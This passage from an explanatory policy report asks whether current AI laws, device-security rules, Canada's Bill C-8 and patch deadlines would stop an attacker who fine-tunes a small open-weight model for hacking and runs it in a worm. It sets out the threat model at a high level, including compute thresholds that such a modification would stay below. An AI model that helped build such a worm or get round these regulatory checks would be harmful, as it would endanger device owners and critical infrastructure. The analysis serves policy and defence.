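That category is right for a worm that never left the laboratory, but it does not measure how likely the harm is, which is what the experts were arguing about. It is also not a government's opinion. The summary and the reasons for the classification are both labelled "AI generated", and the page has a disclaimer that the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

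### Which AI laws would reach the attacker?

Suppose a criminal downloads a small open-weight model from 2025, trains it a little further on hacking, and runs it in a worm on other people's machines. Breaking into computers is already a crime in all the countries discussed here, but the criminal is hard to find, especially when the worm runs on stolen hardware.

The newer AI laws apply mostly to the companies that develop models. They could help if they changed what developers did before releasing a model, or gave somebody a way to stop it afterwards.

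**The United States.** A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but that the government has also used firmer methods. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

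The order to Anthropic came ten days after the Toronto preprint, but it concerned closed models. It worked because Anthropic runs those models on computers it controls. If the department gave the same order to the developer of the criminal's model, the developer could take down the download page, but the worm would keep using the copy it had. Early access could do more for a future open-weight model, because officials would have up to 30 days to find a problem before anyone could download it. But the developer would have to agree to take part, and the framework is for top models rather than ones that fit on a single GPU.

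**California and New York.** According to Halstead and Righetti, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days.

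Both laws apply to developers rather than to the criminal, and they probably wouldn't cover this model anyway. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier took 2.7 × 10²⁴, about one thirty-seventh as many. A large company that publishes both big and small models could therefore comply fully without planning for what a worm might do with the small ones. The reporting deadlines are also weak here, because a developer can't report misuse it has no way of seeing.

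**The European Union.** Of these laws, the EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Halstead and Righetti note that providers of models that pose what the law calls systemic risk must also test for and reduce that risk.

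These powers apply to the developer, even a foreign one that supplies the EU. A ban would make the model harder for new users to get, but it wouldn't delete existing copies.

The criminal has modified the model, and under the Act somebody who modifies a model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025 suggest counting such a person as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Eight hours of extra training on one H100 GPU, as in the experiment that Guan and colleagues cite, would fall far short. At roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, it comes to

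8 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹,

or about a hundred-thousandth of what the invented model needed. A criminal is unlikely to file the paperwork in any case.

**China.** The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese rule could in principle do more than any other to limit what attackers can download. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

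The draft binds exporters. If the criminal's model was Chinese, the exemption would cover it from the day its developer published it. The draft's effect on future models depends largely on how easily the ministry grants the simplified licences.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Whom it reaches in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Under way | Developers that agree to take part | Neither |
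| US export controls, as used in June | Order lifted after about three weeks | Anthropic | Neither |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | Neither, because the model is too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Probably neither |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it | Providers of general-purpose models | The developer |
| China's export controls | Draft | Exporters of listed technologies | Neither, because the model is already public |

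These results don't make the laws useless. Lawmakers were mainly worried about the largest models, and this case involves a small one already in circulation. If the model were much larger and its developer had not yet released it, several of the "neither" entries would change to "the developer", but none would change to "the attacker".

### Making connected devices harder to attack

Other laws apply to the machines that a worm would attack, rather than to the AI model. Connected devices are a sensible place to start because they were the easiest targets in Toronto.

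The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from cameras to software. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. According to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026), manufacturers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, instead of notifying several authorities. Woollacott (2026) also emphasised the tighter timetable in *Cyber Resilience Act*.

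The Toronto worm took five days to reach half its network, so a warning sent within a day could arrive while an outbreak was still small. But the day is counted from when the manufacturer finds out, and a company that sells cheap cameras may not hear about a break-in at a customer's office for weeks. The duty also covers only flaws in products, so the manufacturer has nothing to report if the worm gets in with a password that the owner used on two machines.

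The larger change comes in December 2027, when security becomes a condition of selling digital products in the EU, as Stanislavova wrote in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The regulation will then forbid manufacturers to sell products with known exploitable flaws and generally require them to provide security updates for at least five years. This would remove many of the weaknesses the Toronto worm relied on, whatever model the attacker used.

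The new requirements will take years to have their full effect, though, because they don't generally apply to products that reached the market before the deadline. A camera sold in November 2027 could stay on somebody's wall, without updates, well into the 2030s. Anthropic's October warning was about small AI models spreading within months, and the devices they would use are already in people's homes.

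The United Kingdom acted earlier than the EU but requires less. Since April 2024, its product-security law has banned manufacturers from using the same easily guessed factory password across a range of consumer devices. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for people who find flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. The password rule addresses a weakness that the Toronto team planted on its network. The update rule is weaker than the EU's because a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short period.

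In March 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected devices that meet a security standard. A careful manufacturer might join the scheme to attract customers, but the maker of an unbranded TV box that promises free films has little reason to apply. Such boxes made up most of the Kimwolf network, so the label may have the least effect on the products that most need better security.

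These device laws all bind manufacturers and sellers, not the AI developer or the attacker. Manufacturers and sellers are much easier to find than criminals and have something to lose.

### Canada's infrastructure law

Bill C-8, which the senators were debating when news of the worm came out, received royal assent on 15 June, the same day as Solomon's hearing. The Government of Canada (2026) announced that the bill's changes to telecommunications law took effect immediately. The changes let ministers order telecom companies to act against threats to their networks. The rest of the bill creates the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, which covers designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport.

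The power to give orders would matter in an outbreak. Aaron Shull of the Centre for International Governance Innovation described to the senators a hypothetical case in which a hostile state uses malicious code to shut down a gas pipeline in winter. Even if the government knew how to repair it, no law at the time required the pipeline company to accept the repair, but the new Act would.

The Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026) requires each operator to set up a security programme within 90 days of joining a designated class. The programme must include steps to manage risks, protect critical systems, detect incidents and limit their damage. Segmentation and monitoring would fit these requirements, but the Act doesn't mandate either, and it sets no deadline for installing patches. Regulations will have to supply the details.

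That part of the Act was not yet in force in late June. It takes effect on a date the cabinet chooses, according to the Government of Canada's published text of the law. The public safety minister told senators that the first telecom orders would take about six to 12 months after royal assent, and the regulations for critical systems 12 to 24 months. The timetable below assumes that the cabinet designates operators as soon as the regulations are ready.

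| Step | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| First orders to telecom companies | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| Regulations for critical systems | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Operators' programmes due | September 2027 | September 2028 |

The date in the last row could slip further, because regulators can extend the 90 days more than once. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimates, then by the middle of 2027 a free model could match the ones that broke into the institute's best-defended test network. Canadian operators might still not be required to have written a plan by then. One senator suggested saving time by adopting existing industry standards instead of drafting new ones, and McNair promised to pass the idea on.

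The Act also leaves out most of the people the Toronto team was trying to warn. It covers federally regulated companies in four sectors, so it doesn't bind small businesses, households or provincial hospitals. Senator Hassan Yussuff said most cyber protection in Canada happens at the provincial, territorial and municipal levels. McNair hoped the provinces would copy the law, but they aren't required to.

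### Deadlines for installing patches

The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to speed up their patching but set no deadline. CISA had set deadlines in a November 2021 directive, which required US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, by default within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Private companies also use the catalogue, but the directive doesn't require them to meet its deadlines.

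Two weeks is still nine days longer than a worm like Toronto's would need to reach half of an undefended network. The directive would have done more about the old flaws that were common in the test network. The Toronto team took eleven of its planted flaws from CISA's catalogue, and an agency that had met its deadlines would already have fixed those that were due. It could still have had reused passwords and other setup mistakes, which the catalogue doesn't cover. The directive therefore protects best against well-known attacks, and it covers federal agencies rather than the small companies that the Toronto team expects to become targets.
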